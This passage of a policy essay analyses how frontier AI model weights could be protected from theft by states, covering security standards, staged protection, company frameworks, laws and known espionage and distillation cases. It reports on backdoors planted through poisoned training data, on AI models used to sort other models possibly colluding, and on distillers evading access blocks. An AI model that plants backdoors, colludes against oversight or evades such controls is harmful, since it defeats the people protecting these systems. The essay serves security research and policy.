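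The developer of such a service has to fall back on inspecting outgoing data, and a skilled attacker may be able to evade that. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that limiting that data works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it. Their protected network has no systems open to the public. If Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 needed this protection, it would have to stop selling Fable 5, which has the same weights.

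The arithmetic may also explain why RAND's experts disagreed about output limits. Some thought the limits extremely useful and compatible with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The first view fits a model that serves a few thousand employees, and the second fits one that serves users worldwide.

Bandwidth limits of this kind do not protect algorithmic insights or prevent distillation. A ten-page description of a training method is about 30 kilobytes, which takes less than three seconds to send at 100 kilobits per second. Ten thousand transcripts of 10,000 tokens each, enough to meet Anthropic's size threshold for a successful distillation attempt, would take about nine hours. In both cases the thief would still have to get the material across the air gap, but its small size also makes it easier to carry out of the building.

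### Can anyone build it?

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. It thought the missing measures might take around five years to develop, until about 2029, and was unsure that anyone would develop them without being asked. The task force behind the SL5 Standard is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

That may be too late for the model the standard is designed for. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that houses the task force, predicts that on the current path level 5 will probably not exist before AI can automate AI research. OpenAI's target for automated researchers falls at the start of the task force's range.

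A narrower version of level 5 seems closer. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for data centers that only run trained models, and concludes that they can be built today with proven technology. The design splits the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the designs of the most critical components behave as specified.

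This is compatible with the 2024 judgment, because the design avoids much of what made the problem so hard by limiting connectivity, keeping software fixed and admitting few people. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. A research laboratory changes its software constantly, so the design could protect a finished model but not the work of training the next one. It is still only a design, and RAND advises starting detailed engineering and prototypes.

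Chips are one of the main obstacles to protecting the rest. Thiergart and colleagues describe the gaps in Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia AI chips. Blackwell can isolate its memory and check code, but only by relying on a protected area of the server's central processor, whereas the draft calls for the AI chip to protect itself. Commercial chip makers also don't design against physical attacks, which a state might well try.

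Even with signed code, an attacker who controls the server may be able to run small, individually approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. For example, one operation might copy a few numbers into a different part of memory, and another might send out whatever is stored there. Possible defenses include having the chip accept only approved sequences, or merging many small operations into larger programs that engineers have checked as a whole. Neither has been shown to work for everything a laboratory does, and the draft lists this as an open question.

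A developer can't add security features to the chips on its own, because those features have to be in the design before manufacturing starts. Products for locking weights to particular hardware are also at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, September 2026) describes one such scheme from the company OPAQUE, whose public demonstration used synthetic evidence in place of proof from real chips.

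Training across several sites may be harder still, because no network connects the enclaves directly and large transfers have to go by courier. The difficulty is delay rather than volume. A courier who carries two terabytes once a day moves as much data as a line running at 185 megabits per second, but machines that train a model together normally combine their results many times an hour, and here they could do so only once a day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, might work despite the delay, but they call the idea speculative.

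They would relax the rule if someone could show that long-distance links are safe from a state, but they are not sure that even several encryption devices in a row would be enough. The NSA's December warning gives them another reason for caution. A developer that wants both level 5 security and the largest possible training run may therefore have to put all its chips at one site, which would need enough electricity to run them.

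Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify that a site meets the standard. The draft says it is unclear how much such a certificate is worth compared with a government's. Supporters of the standard have good reason to want an outside inspector, given the argument that companies underspend on security.

### What it would cost

Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top state. Nevo expects building such facilities to cost "tens of billions" of dollars, a rough figure but the only published estimate for a full-scale site among these proposals. The government would own the facilities, and companies would help run them, much as contractors run the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo would start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch.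 In an emergency, these sites could also house a model found to be dangerous after training.

For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that an ordinary one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $8.5 million per megawatt each year, or $8.5 billion in total, counting both construction and operation. At that rate, Nevo's $20 billion would pay for a little more than two years of one ordinary site, so it is a large sum for a government program but not for this industry.

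Nevo's estimate also doesn't separate the cost of security from that of the data center, which a developer would have to pay for anyway. As an illustration, if security added a tenth to Epoch AI's figure, it would cost $850 million a year. Rosen and Covino want the government and industry to run a small secure pilot partly to find out what the measures cost, which suggests that even supporters don't know.

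Delaying security probably makes it more expensive. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that security is simpler and cheaper to build in from the start, and that some features can't be added later. Companies plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, and IAPS says these sites are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. Construction is already under way, but official guidance is still arriving. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines the gaps in current sites and makes basic recommendations, was still a draft in July.

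Construction estimates also leave out how security would affect the work. Among the measures for levels 4 and 5, RAND's experts disagreed most about those likely to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture, and their estimates of the benefits and drawbacks varied widely. A researcher in a Red Zone, for example, has no phone, can't join a video call and may have to wait for a signature before she can test her code.

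## The case for raising security in stages

A laboratory can spare most of its researchers these conditions by reserving them for the few models that need them. Under staged protection, a developer matches each model's security to its capabilities, raising the level as models pass set thresholds. A model good at summarizing contracts would stay under commercial security, while one that could automate AI research would move into something like the SL5 Standard's Weight Enclaves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all adopted versions of this approach. Staged protection should cost much less than securing every model against state attackers, but a company has to predict each threshold early enough to prepare the next level of security.

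### Choosing what to protect most

*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues for starting with the models that companies use internally. A company would compare each of these with its best public model. If the internal model posed more risk, the company would give it stronger protection, enough to stop at least RAND's class 4 attackers. Likely candidates include models without safeguards, which staff use for safety tests, and models that researchers have trained to misbehave so that they can study the behavior. They also include models fine-tuned for hacking or biology, and unreleased models that help with AI research.

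Internal models have relatively few users, so a company could learn how the measures affect a small group before imposing them on everyone. The essay also recommends that companies ask staff which measures they could accept, because proposals that ignore the burden on employees will probably fail.

The benefit of extra protection depends on why a model is riskier. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from February 2024, describes how the speaker's research group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Doing this to a frontier model would cost more, but a state could easily afford it. If a laboratory protects the version without safeguards at level 4 and leaves the ordinary version at level 3, a thief can steal the ordinary version and remove its safeguards. Anthropic would have the same problem if it protected Mythos 5 more strictly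 than Fable 5, since the two share their weights. Stricter protection makes more sense when a model's weights contain something that is missing from every copy with weaker protection, such as the results of extra training on biological data.

A company may also fail to notice that a model needs protection. Staff often make internal variants that nobody plans to release, and these may never get the tests that would show they had passed a threshold. *Closing the AI Security Gap* therefore recommends an automated process that sorts every internal model and sends the worrying ones for full testing. AI could do the sorting, though the essay warns that models might collude.

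### Thresholds in the companies' policies

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives a detailed example of a threshold. METR wrote the framework as a template for an imaginary developer and does not present it as an ideal policy. A model reaches the cyberattack threshold when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer must have level 3 security before developing such a model. It tests models during training each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubles, and again before giving a model to new teams or connecting it to new tools. It also has to describe at least one tier beyond what its models can do and estimate when they will reach it.

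OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. Models that have reached Critical, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, need additional security during development, even if OpenAI never releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this as an exception among such policies, but finds the details of the additional security vague or missing. A model above the High threshold but not clearly at Critical would get no extra protection under this rule. OpenAI's doubts about Astra show that this can happen.

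Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 ties its thresholds to RAND's security levels. It recommends level 2 for models that give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its highest recommendation, level 4, is for a model that could fully automate the work of Google's own AI research teams, since a thief could use such a model to build better ones.

Anthropic used to make the firmest promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. But the same version weakened the security standard for Anthropic's next models by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered. The new version took effect eight days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under that standard.

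Version 3.0, from February 2026, went further and separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Anthropic said that trying to do both at once had made its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, centers on a roadmap of goals and regular risk reports, and covers the old safety levels only in an appendix. The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updates to two, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

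The old promise was especially hard to keep for security against states. Level 5 was out of reach, so a company whose model needed it would have had to stop, perhaps for years, while its competitors carried on. The research organization GovAI writes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments a company won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem partly right. A promise that a company would break protects nobody, but a company that expects to keep its promise has a strong reason to start building the security early.

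Anthropic's roadmap instead sets goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal from February 2026 to develop an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. The target was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic finished in October. That goal didn't concern theft, but target dates also suit the construction of secure facilities, because a company can schedule construction without waiting for a model to pass a test. The weakness is that Anthropic can change its own dates, although it publishes a record of the changes.

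### When the threshold comes too late

A company that needs a security measure in place when its models reach a certain threshold has to start work early enough to finish by then. The faster AI progresses, the weaker its models will be when that work has to start. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months before.

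METR's example threshold is the ability to solve eight-hour hacking challenges. If the length of the challenges a model can solve doubles every four months, a two-year project spans six doublings. Eight hours halved six times is 7.5 minutes, so the project must begin when models can solve 7.5-minute challenges if it is to finish by the time they reach the threshold.

| Lead time of the measure | Start when models solve challenges of this length (doubling every 8 months) | Start when models solve challenges of this length (doubling every 4 months) |
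|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 hours 45 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 1 year | 2 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour |
| 2 years | 1 hour | 7.5 minutes |
| 5 years | 2.7 minutes | Less than 1 second |

Real progress is less regular than this. Still, a company can reasonably wait for a warning sign before starting a security measure that takes six months, because a model that solves three-hour challenges is clearly getting close. It would have to start a five-year measure when its models could do almost nothing of the kind, before any test result could show the need for it.

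This is a serious problem for staged protection, because RAND estimated in 2024 that the missing level 5 measures would also take five years to develop. To address it, the task force behind the SL5 Standard proposes that developers build the slow parts, such as buildings and chips, by 2028 or 2029, without waiting for any model to reach a threshold. They could then activate the rest within six months.

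The plan works like a financial option, in which a buyer pays now for the right to do something later. Suppose the slow parts cost a developer $1 billion, and working under level 5 rules would slow it by one month of progress a year. A developer that finishes the building in 2027 and activates it in 2029 spends the money early but avoids two years of the rules, which puts it two months ahead of one that applied them from the start. If the dangerous model never arrives, it has lost $1 billion, but its researchers have never had to work under the rules. Without the building, it could reach the threshold and be unable to get level 5 security in time, however much it spent.

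But being able to move to level 5 later is only useful once the parts that take longest to build are in place, and automated researchers may arrive before then. Even with the building finished, six months is a long time at the current pace of AI development. A developer that misjudged the threshold would have nowhere safe to keep a dangerous model, and would have to delay training it or accept the risk of theft.

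Anthropic has recently shown that it will hold back the release of models. On November 30, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on developers' choices, including whether they are willing to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

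Pausing releases, however, reduces the risk of theft only slightly. It keeps the new weights off public-facing servers, but employees can still use them, so a pause wouldn't hinder a thief inside the company or one who has taken over an employee's laptop. To remove the risk, a developer would have to delay training. Anthropic says it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if its policy doesn't require it.

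Hiring and vetting staff also takes time. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen in early 2024, according to the February 2024 talk by one of those two. So a commercial security team can grow quite fast. Vetting staff to the standard of an intelligence agency is slower, and a company that waits for the threshold may have the enclave ready but too few people vetted to enter it.

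### Harm that comes before the threshold

Even a perfectly timed increase in security may come too late to stop sabotage. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to put a backdoor into models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). An attacker can place such documents on public websites and wait for a developer to collect them as training data. The model then already contains the backdoor when the developer tests it, finds that it has passed a threshold and moves it into an enclave.

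The models in that experiment were small, and larger ones might behave differently. But Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 frontier models in which larger models learned malicious behavior faster than smaller ones from small amounts of poisoned data. If that finding holds, a developer has to apply strict controls to the training data of any model that might pass a threshold, long before knowing whether it will.

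Raising security in stages can come too late to protect algorithmic insights. Researchers usually find a better training method before they train the model that makes it valuable, often while working on small models that nobody would think of guarding. By the time the large model is tested, the method may have been in shared documents and chat messages for a year. Staged security therefore works best for the weights of a finished model, which don't exist until training produces them. Even then, a thief may get a model that tested just below a threshold and later raise its capabilities above that threshold with better tools or further training.

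### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets companies choose their own level of security, but large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders, and how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If the SL5 Standard became one of those practices, a company would at least have to explain what it had done about it.

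A company can satisfy this part of SB 53 by describing modest security measures and then carrying them out. It would be in more trouble if it promised level 4 and delivered level 3. The law therefore makes companies' promises more reliable but may also encourage them to promise less.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes into more detail. METR's template, which draws mainly on the code, has developers encrypt unreleased weights, limit unmonitored access inside the company and take measures against insider threats. These security requirements apply only to models at least as capable as one that anybody can download. Protection is therefore staged, but the threshold rises as more capable open models are released, which exempts some closed models. If the open model GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos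 5, as one blogger rates it, the exemption already covers some quite capable models.

Neither text tells a company to prepare for a foreign intelligence service, and the Illinois law leaves that open too.

### What Washington offers

The US government has so far preferred to offer companies help rather than give them orders. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, directed defense, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" by October 3. The partnerships may include intelligence about threats, joint exercises in which government hackers attack a company's AI systems, help with vetting staff and protecting data centers, and security research that companies "cannot undertake alone". This research could shorten the long lead time for level 5.

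The memorandum also ordered a plan, due within 90 days, for government access to computing power. Subject to funding, the plan should include advanced AI computing facilities with high security requirements. If the government builds these facilities, it could use them to test parts of level 5 before any company has to depend on that level.

An executive order from June 2 takes the same voluntary approach. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it encourages developers to give the government and trusted partners early access to their models and explicitly disclaims mandatory licensing. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) adds that the order presents protecting American intellectual property from adversaries as one of its aims.

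On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the process. In Mascellino's account, the controls address dangerous capabilities and models that break into other systems, but none specifically covers model theft.

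The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also signed an executive order that day, but the *Fact Sheet* (The White House, 2026) describes it as replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The outside auditors could still help with security if the companies chose to let them examine how well the companies protect their model weights.

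### Four ways to enforce a standard

A security standard does little if nobody has to meet it. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked at seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They drew on these systems and on interviews with experts to develop four models for AI, and rated each on how much security it would achieve, how likely companies would be to comply and how heavily it would burden them.

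| Model | Who has to take part | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
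| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. Only government-enforced standards explicitly include protecting models from states as a goal. Under this approach, Congress would pass a law and a new institute in the Commerce Department would run the system. A developer would register its model, be assigned a tier based on the model's risk, and submit a security plan for the institute to approve and inspect. Government hackers would test the defenses, and the institute could suspend the developer's operations if the developer failed to fix the problems they found.

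Federal purchasing is easier to use because it needs no new law. But a company can avoid the rules by giving up government sales, and it has no such sales left to lose once the government stops buying from it. This has nearly happened. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, recount how the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors after the company refused to drop limits on the military's use of its model. A security rule that depended on Pentagon contracts would then have had little effect on one of the leading developers.

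An industry body would know best which measures are practical, and companies might be more willing to follow rules they had helped write. However, it would have to keep the rules lenient enough for companies to join, so it is a poor way to get any company to level 5.

The United States is closest to self-regulation with government help. SB 53 legally requires companies to follow their own frameworks, and NSPM-11 offers much of the assistance that Mitch and colleagues list under this approach, including intelligence, vetting and test attacks. They think such help can improve security in particular areas, but only at companies that accept it. They advise choosing an approach according to how dangerous frontier AI is likely to become, and recommend government-enforced standards for those who think catastrophes are possible. This advice fits with raising security in stages, and a country could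 also change its approach as capabilities grow. But that would also take time, since Congress has to pass a law and a new institute has to hire inspectors before anyone can enforce a standard.

### Should the state take charge?

Under all four of these models, the company keeps its weights and runs its own security. A government could instead take over protection, as in Nevo's proposal for government-owned sites that companies help to run.

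The main argument for this is that a state has powers no company has. It can intercept a foreign service's communications, find out whom that service is trying to recruit and arrest its agents. It already runs networks for top-secret work. It also has a reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits the public. The speaker in the February 2024 talk guessed that level 5 would take roughly a third of an AI company's total budget. He thought companies had enough incentive to reach level 3, or perhaps level 4, but not level 5. Even he preferred a partnership between government and industry to a takeover.

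But the government's own record is mixed. He also described how Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the Office of Personnel Management, which held the forms people fill out for a security clearance. The forms cover debts, past relationships and foreign contacts, which is much of what a blackmailer would want to know. The CIA kept its files in a different database, but this didn't protect officers posing as diplomats. China could look for diplomats missing from the stolen records, and the United States had to withdraw a number of officers from their posts.

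A government that vetted everyone with access to frontier weights would create a file on each of them. An intelligence service that stole the files would know whom to approach and what to threaten them with. Good vetting may still be worth that risk, but the files would need the same level of protection as the weights.

A state would also depend on the companies for expertise. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the government as a customer of a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. A state could guard the building, but it would still need a company's engineers to train and run the model, and those engineers are among the insiders it would be guarding against.

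Another objection concerns the power a government would gain by holding a model's weights. The limits that Anthropic refused to drop barred the Pentagon from using its model in lethal autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. A company can insist on such limits only because it controls the model. A government that held the weights could use them without asking, restrained only by the law, and only as far as officials followed it. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, questions whether anyone trusts the current White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI. Nguyen thinks Congress, not the executive alone, should decide what the government may do with AI in national security.

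The state can do more without taking custody of the weights. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will produce the security research that AI needs. They propose that intelligence agencies test companies' defenses, that NIST write voluntary security frameworks, and that companies and agencies share information about threats through a new center. They also want government research agencies to fund programs on AI security. These measures avoid the objection about power because the company keeps the weights, but the company can also decline to take part.

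Government ownership alone wouldn't shorten the wait for level 5 either. A public site needs the same shielded rooms, vetted staff and specially designed chips as a private one, and work on these has to start years before the model exists. The government could help pay for them now and decide later who should run the site, which would give Congress time to limit what officials may do with a model they control.

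## Whether states are trying to take AI models, and how

Preparing years in advance for level 5 makes sense only if states are likely to try to take the models. The public evidence consists mainly of six cases. No one took the weights of a frontier model in any of them, and only one has led to a court finding that the thief meant to help a foreign government.

| Case | What outsiders or employees reached | Route | Evidence of a state |
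|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Staff discussions of new technology | Hacked internal forum | None public |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Designs for AI chips and data-center software | Employee's personal cloud account | Jury found intent to benefit China |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview | Key obtained by contractors | None public |
| OpenAI, reported September 2026 | A way into the company's systems | Researchers using Claude in a bug-hunting program | None |
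| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Possibly executives' conversations | Hidden recorder (alleged) | Alleged contacts with Saudi officials, but no espionage charge |
| Several US developers, since 2024 | Billions of tokens of model output | Customer accounts, often through resellers | US agencies say China's government was "likely" aware |

### Break-ins from outside

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker copied details from these discussions but did not reach the systems that held the models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and it did not inform the FBI. But after the breach Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China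 and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

Both reactions are understandable, because a lone hacker's success is not evidence of what Chinese intelligence was doing in 2023, but an intelligence service with far more people could presumably have got in too. Good commercial security is supposed to stop a lone hacker, so treating the models as ordinary software should have been enough if OpenAI had carried out that security well. Treating them as contested assets would also have limited the damage after the break-in, because need-to-know rules would have kept most projects off a forum that the whole staff could read.

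The contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026 didn't need a state's resources either. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that unauthorized users reached the model on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its restricted-access program. Their key worked for two weeks, long enough to reach Anthropic's size threshold for distillation by collecting one transcript every two minutes. There is no public sign that they collected that many, but a foreign intelligence service with the same key could easily have done so.

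Commercial controls would have stopped them if Anthropic had applied those controls as strictly to its suppliers' platforms as to its own. The key would have been useless on a closed network. The same essay mentions two leaks from March 2026 that involved no attacker. Anthropic revealed information about Mythos Preview early through a badly configured publishing system, and it accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

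In September 2026, Rao described for CBS News how researchers working under a bug-hunting program used Claude, a rival company's model, to break into OpenAI. This was not a theft or the work of a state, and such programs are part of good commercial security. But a foreign service that found the same flaw would keep quiet and use it, so the case is a reason to doubt the defenses even though the researchers meant no harm.

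### Two employees

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, already had access to the secrets he took. In March 2024, the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced four counts of trade-secret theft against him and alleged that he was secretly working for two Chinese technology companies. Prosecutors said he avoided detection by pasting text from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those from Google's network to a personal account. He started in May 2022, and Google didn't discover the uploads until the end of December 2023.

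The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train and run AI models, so they were closer to algorithmic insights than to weights, and were too small for any limit on outgoing data to block.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10. Economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, whether or not that government asked for it. The evidence included Ding's application to a Chinese talent program, in which he said he would help China catch up in computing infrastructure. The verdict is good evidence that he wanted to help the Chinese state, but it doesn't establish that Chinese intelligence recruited or directed him.

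This case is awkward for supporters of commercial security because Ding was the kind of insider that level 3 is supposed to stop, and few companies have more security experience than Google. But Google could have closed the route he used without a sealed building, by blocking uploads to personal accounts, and a review of his activity could have found the uploads a year earlier.

The recording device at OpenAI is weaker evidence so far, because no jury has heard the case. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the government's version. Around September 30, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents, and OpenAI concluded it had been there about two days. Meetings in the room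 often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government.

On October 9 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. On several dates, cameras had recorded him near a room where he had no authority to attend meetings. Prosecutors say he uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). OpenAI says it has seen no sign of stolen source code or customer data.

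Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is due to start on January 20, 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, and the complaint doesn't allege any spying (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*).

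The evidence of a Saudi connection comes from the dispute over Alfozan's bail. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family and planned to fly to Riyadh on October 12 with his wife and son, on one-way tickets. They also say the Saudi government booked the flights, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to pay his bond, whatever the amount. Judge Alex Tse called the offer "problematic" in October but released Alfozan on a $1 million bond in late November, with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. Prosecutors then asked the court to send Alfozan back to jail, and a hearing was set for December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

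Flights booked by a government would be consistent with an intelligence operation, but also with a government helping a well-connected citizen for some other reason. A bail hearing isn't designed to settle which is true. For now, the case shows that someone could hide a microphone where OpenAI's executives met.

If the allegations are true, ordinary security measures worked fairly well. Staff found the recorder quickly, and cameras helped to identify a suspect. But two days of executive meetings could reveal a lot, and leaked information, like stolen weights, can't be taken back. The SL5 Standard addresses this threat by banning microphones in a Red Zone, but the ban would have helped only if the executives had met there and the guards had found a device small enough to hide behind a television.

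Some people may be applying for jobs at AI companies to gain access to their models. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic told investors that applicants using false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them. Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join. However, applicants may use false identities for reasons other than stealing a model. North Korea, for example, has placed many remote workers in foreign companies mainly to earn their salaries.

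### Copying models through customer accounts

The largest documented effort to copy American models was carried out by querying them. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), by the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency), names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have made millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, extracted billions of tokens, and trained their own models on the results.

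American developers block access from China, so the companies used intermediaries. They sent some requests through cloud providers or through resellers that combine many customers' traffic and hide who sent what. They sent others through "transfer stations", gray-market services that relay requests from a permitted country. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of programmers. When a developer blocked one route, software automatically switched to another, and other software checked the quality of the answers in case the developer had started to tamper with them.

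According to the agencies, MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

Part of the advisory is imprecise. It says DeepSeek drew on a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until late September 2025. It also includes GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot AI allegedly distilled, though OpenAI makes that model's weights freely available. These problems are a reason not to rely on the details about any one company, but they don't undermine the main finding, since Anthropic's own work on defenses suggests that it takes distillation seriously.

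The agencies also make only a limited claim about the Chinese state, that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". In the US intelligence community's standard vocabulary, "likely" means a 55 to 80 percent probability. A government can know what its companies are doing without having ordered or paid for it. The advisory is therefore good evidence that Chinese companies want the capabilities of American models, but much weaker evidence that Chinese intelligence is trying to obtain them.

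No protection for the weights would have stopped this, because the companies never needed them. Ten billion tokens come to about 40 gigabytes of text, or 2 percent of the size of a two-terabyte model. Collected over a year from a service that produces a trillion tokens a day, they would be less than 0.003 percent of its output. The agencies advise developers to look for signs of distillation, such as new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits, and to share what they find with each other and with cloud companies. They also suggest subtly worsening the answers sent to suspected distillers. That could hurt an honest customer who uses a model heavily, and the customer might never learn why.

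Treating the model as a contested asset would stop distillation only if the developer stopped selling access or limited sales to customers it had vetted. The agencies say Moonshot AI took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public.

The advisory also weakens the argument that guarding weights achieves little because Chinese companies soon catch up anyway. Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, is among the six companies accused of distillation. If its models caught up partly by learning from American ones, better defenses against distillation might have slowed them down and preserved the American developers' lead for longer.

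### What silence can show

No company or government has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. This is reassuring only if the public would probably hear about such a theft.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state has already stolen a powerful AI model. If nine out of ten such thefts became public, the lack of any report should lower the estimate to about 4 percent. If only one in ten became public, the estimate should fall only to about 28 percent.

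Criminals who stole a frontier model would probably be noticed, because they would have to demand a ransom or find a buyer, and either could expose them. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that no gang has stolen one and tried to make money from it. But an intelligence service can use a stolen model in secret for years. Spies can also go undetected for a long time, as Klaus Fuchs did after passing atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union during the Second World War.

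A company that discovers a theft may also keep it secret. OpenAI's 2023 breach became public only when the press reported it more than a year later. California's SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic now has a stricter duty as a listed company, since US securities rules require it to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack matters to investors. But the rule doesn't cover attacks the company never detects, and the US attorney general can delay disclosure for reasons of national security, which a state's theft of a frontier model might well involve.

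There is also indirect evidence that states are trying. The top cyber powers can carry out many class 4 operations a year, China's spy chief has named particular American models, and the suspected breach of CIA and FBI networks points to hackers tied to China. At least one of these powers has probably tried to get into a frontier laboratory. It may have taken emails, research plans or lists of employees rather than weights, since these are easier to steal and may be enough for what a state wants.

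### The falling cost of an attack

The case for commercial security depends partly on attacks being expensive, because a state with only a few teams has to choose its targets. AI is making attacks cheaper. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, about tests on a simulated company network. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

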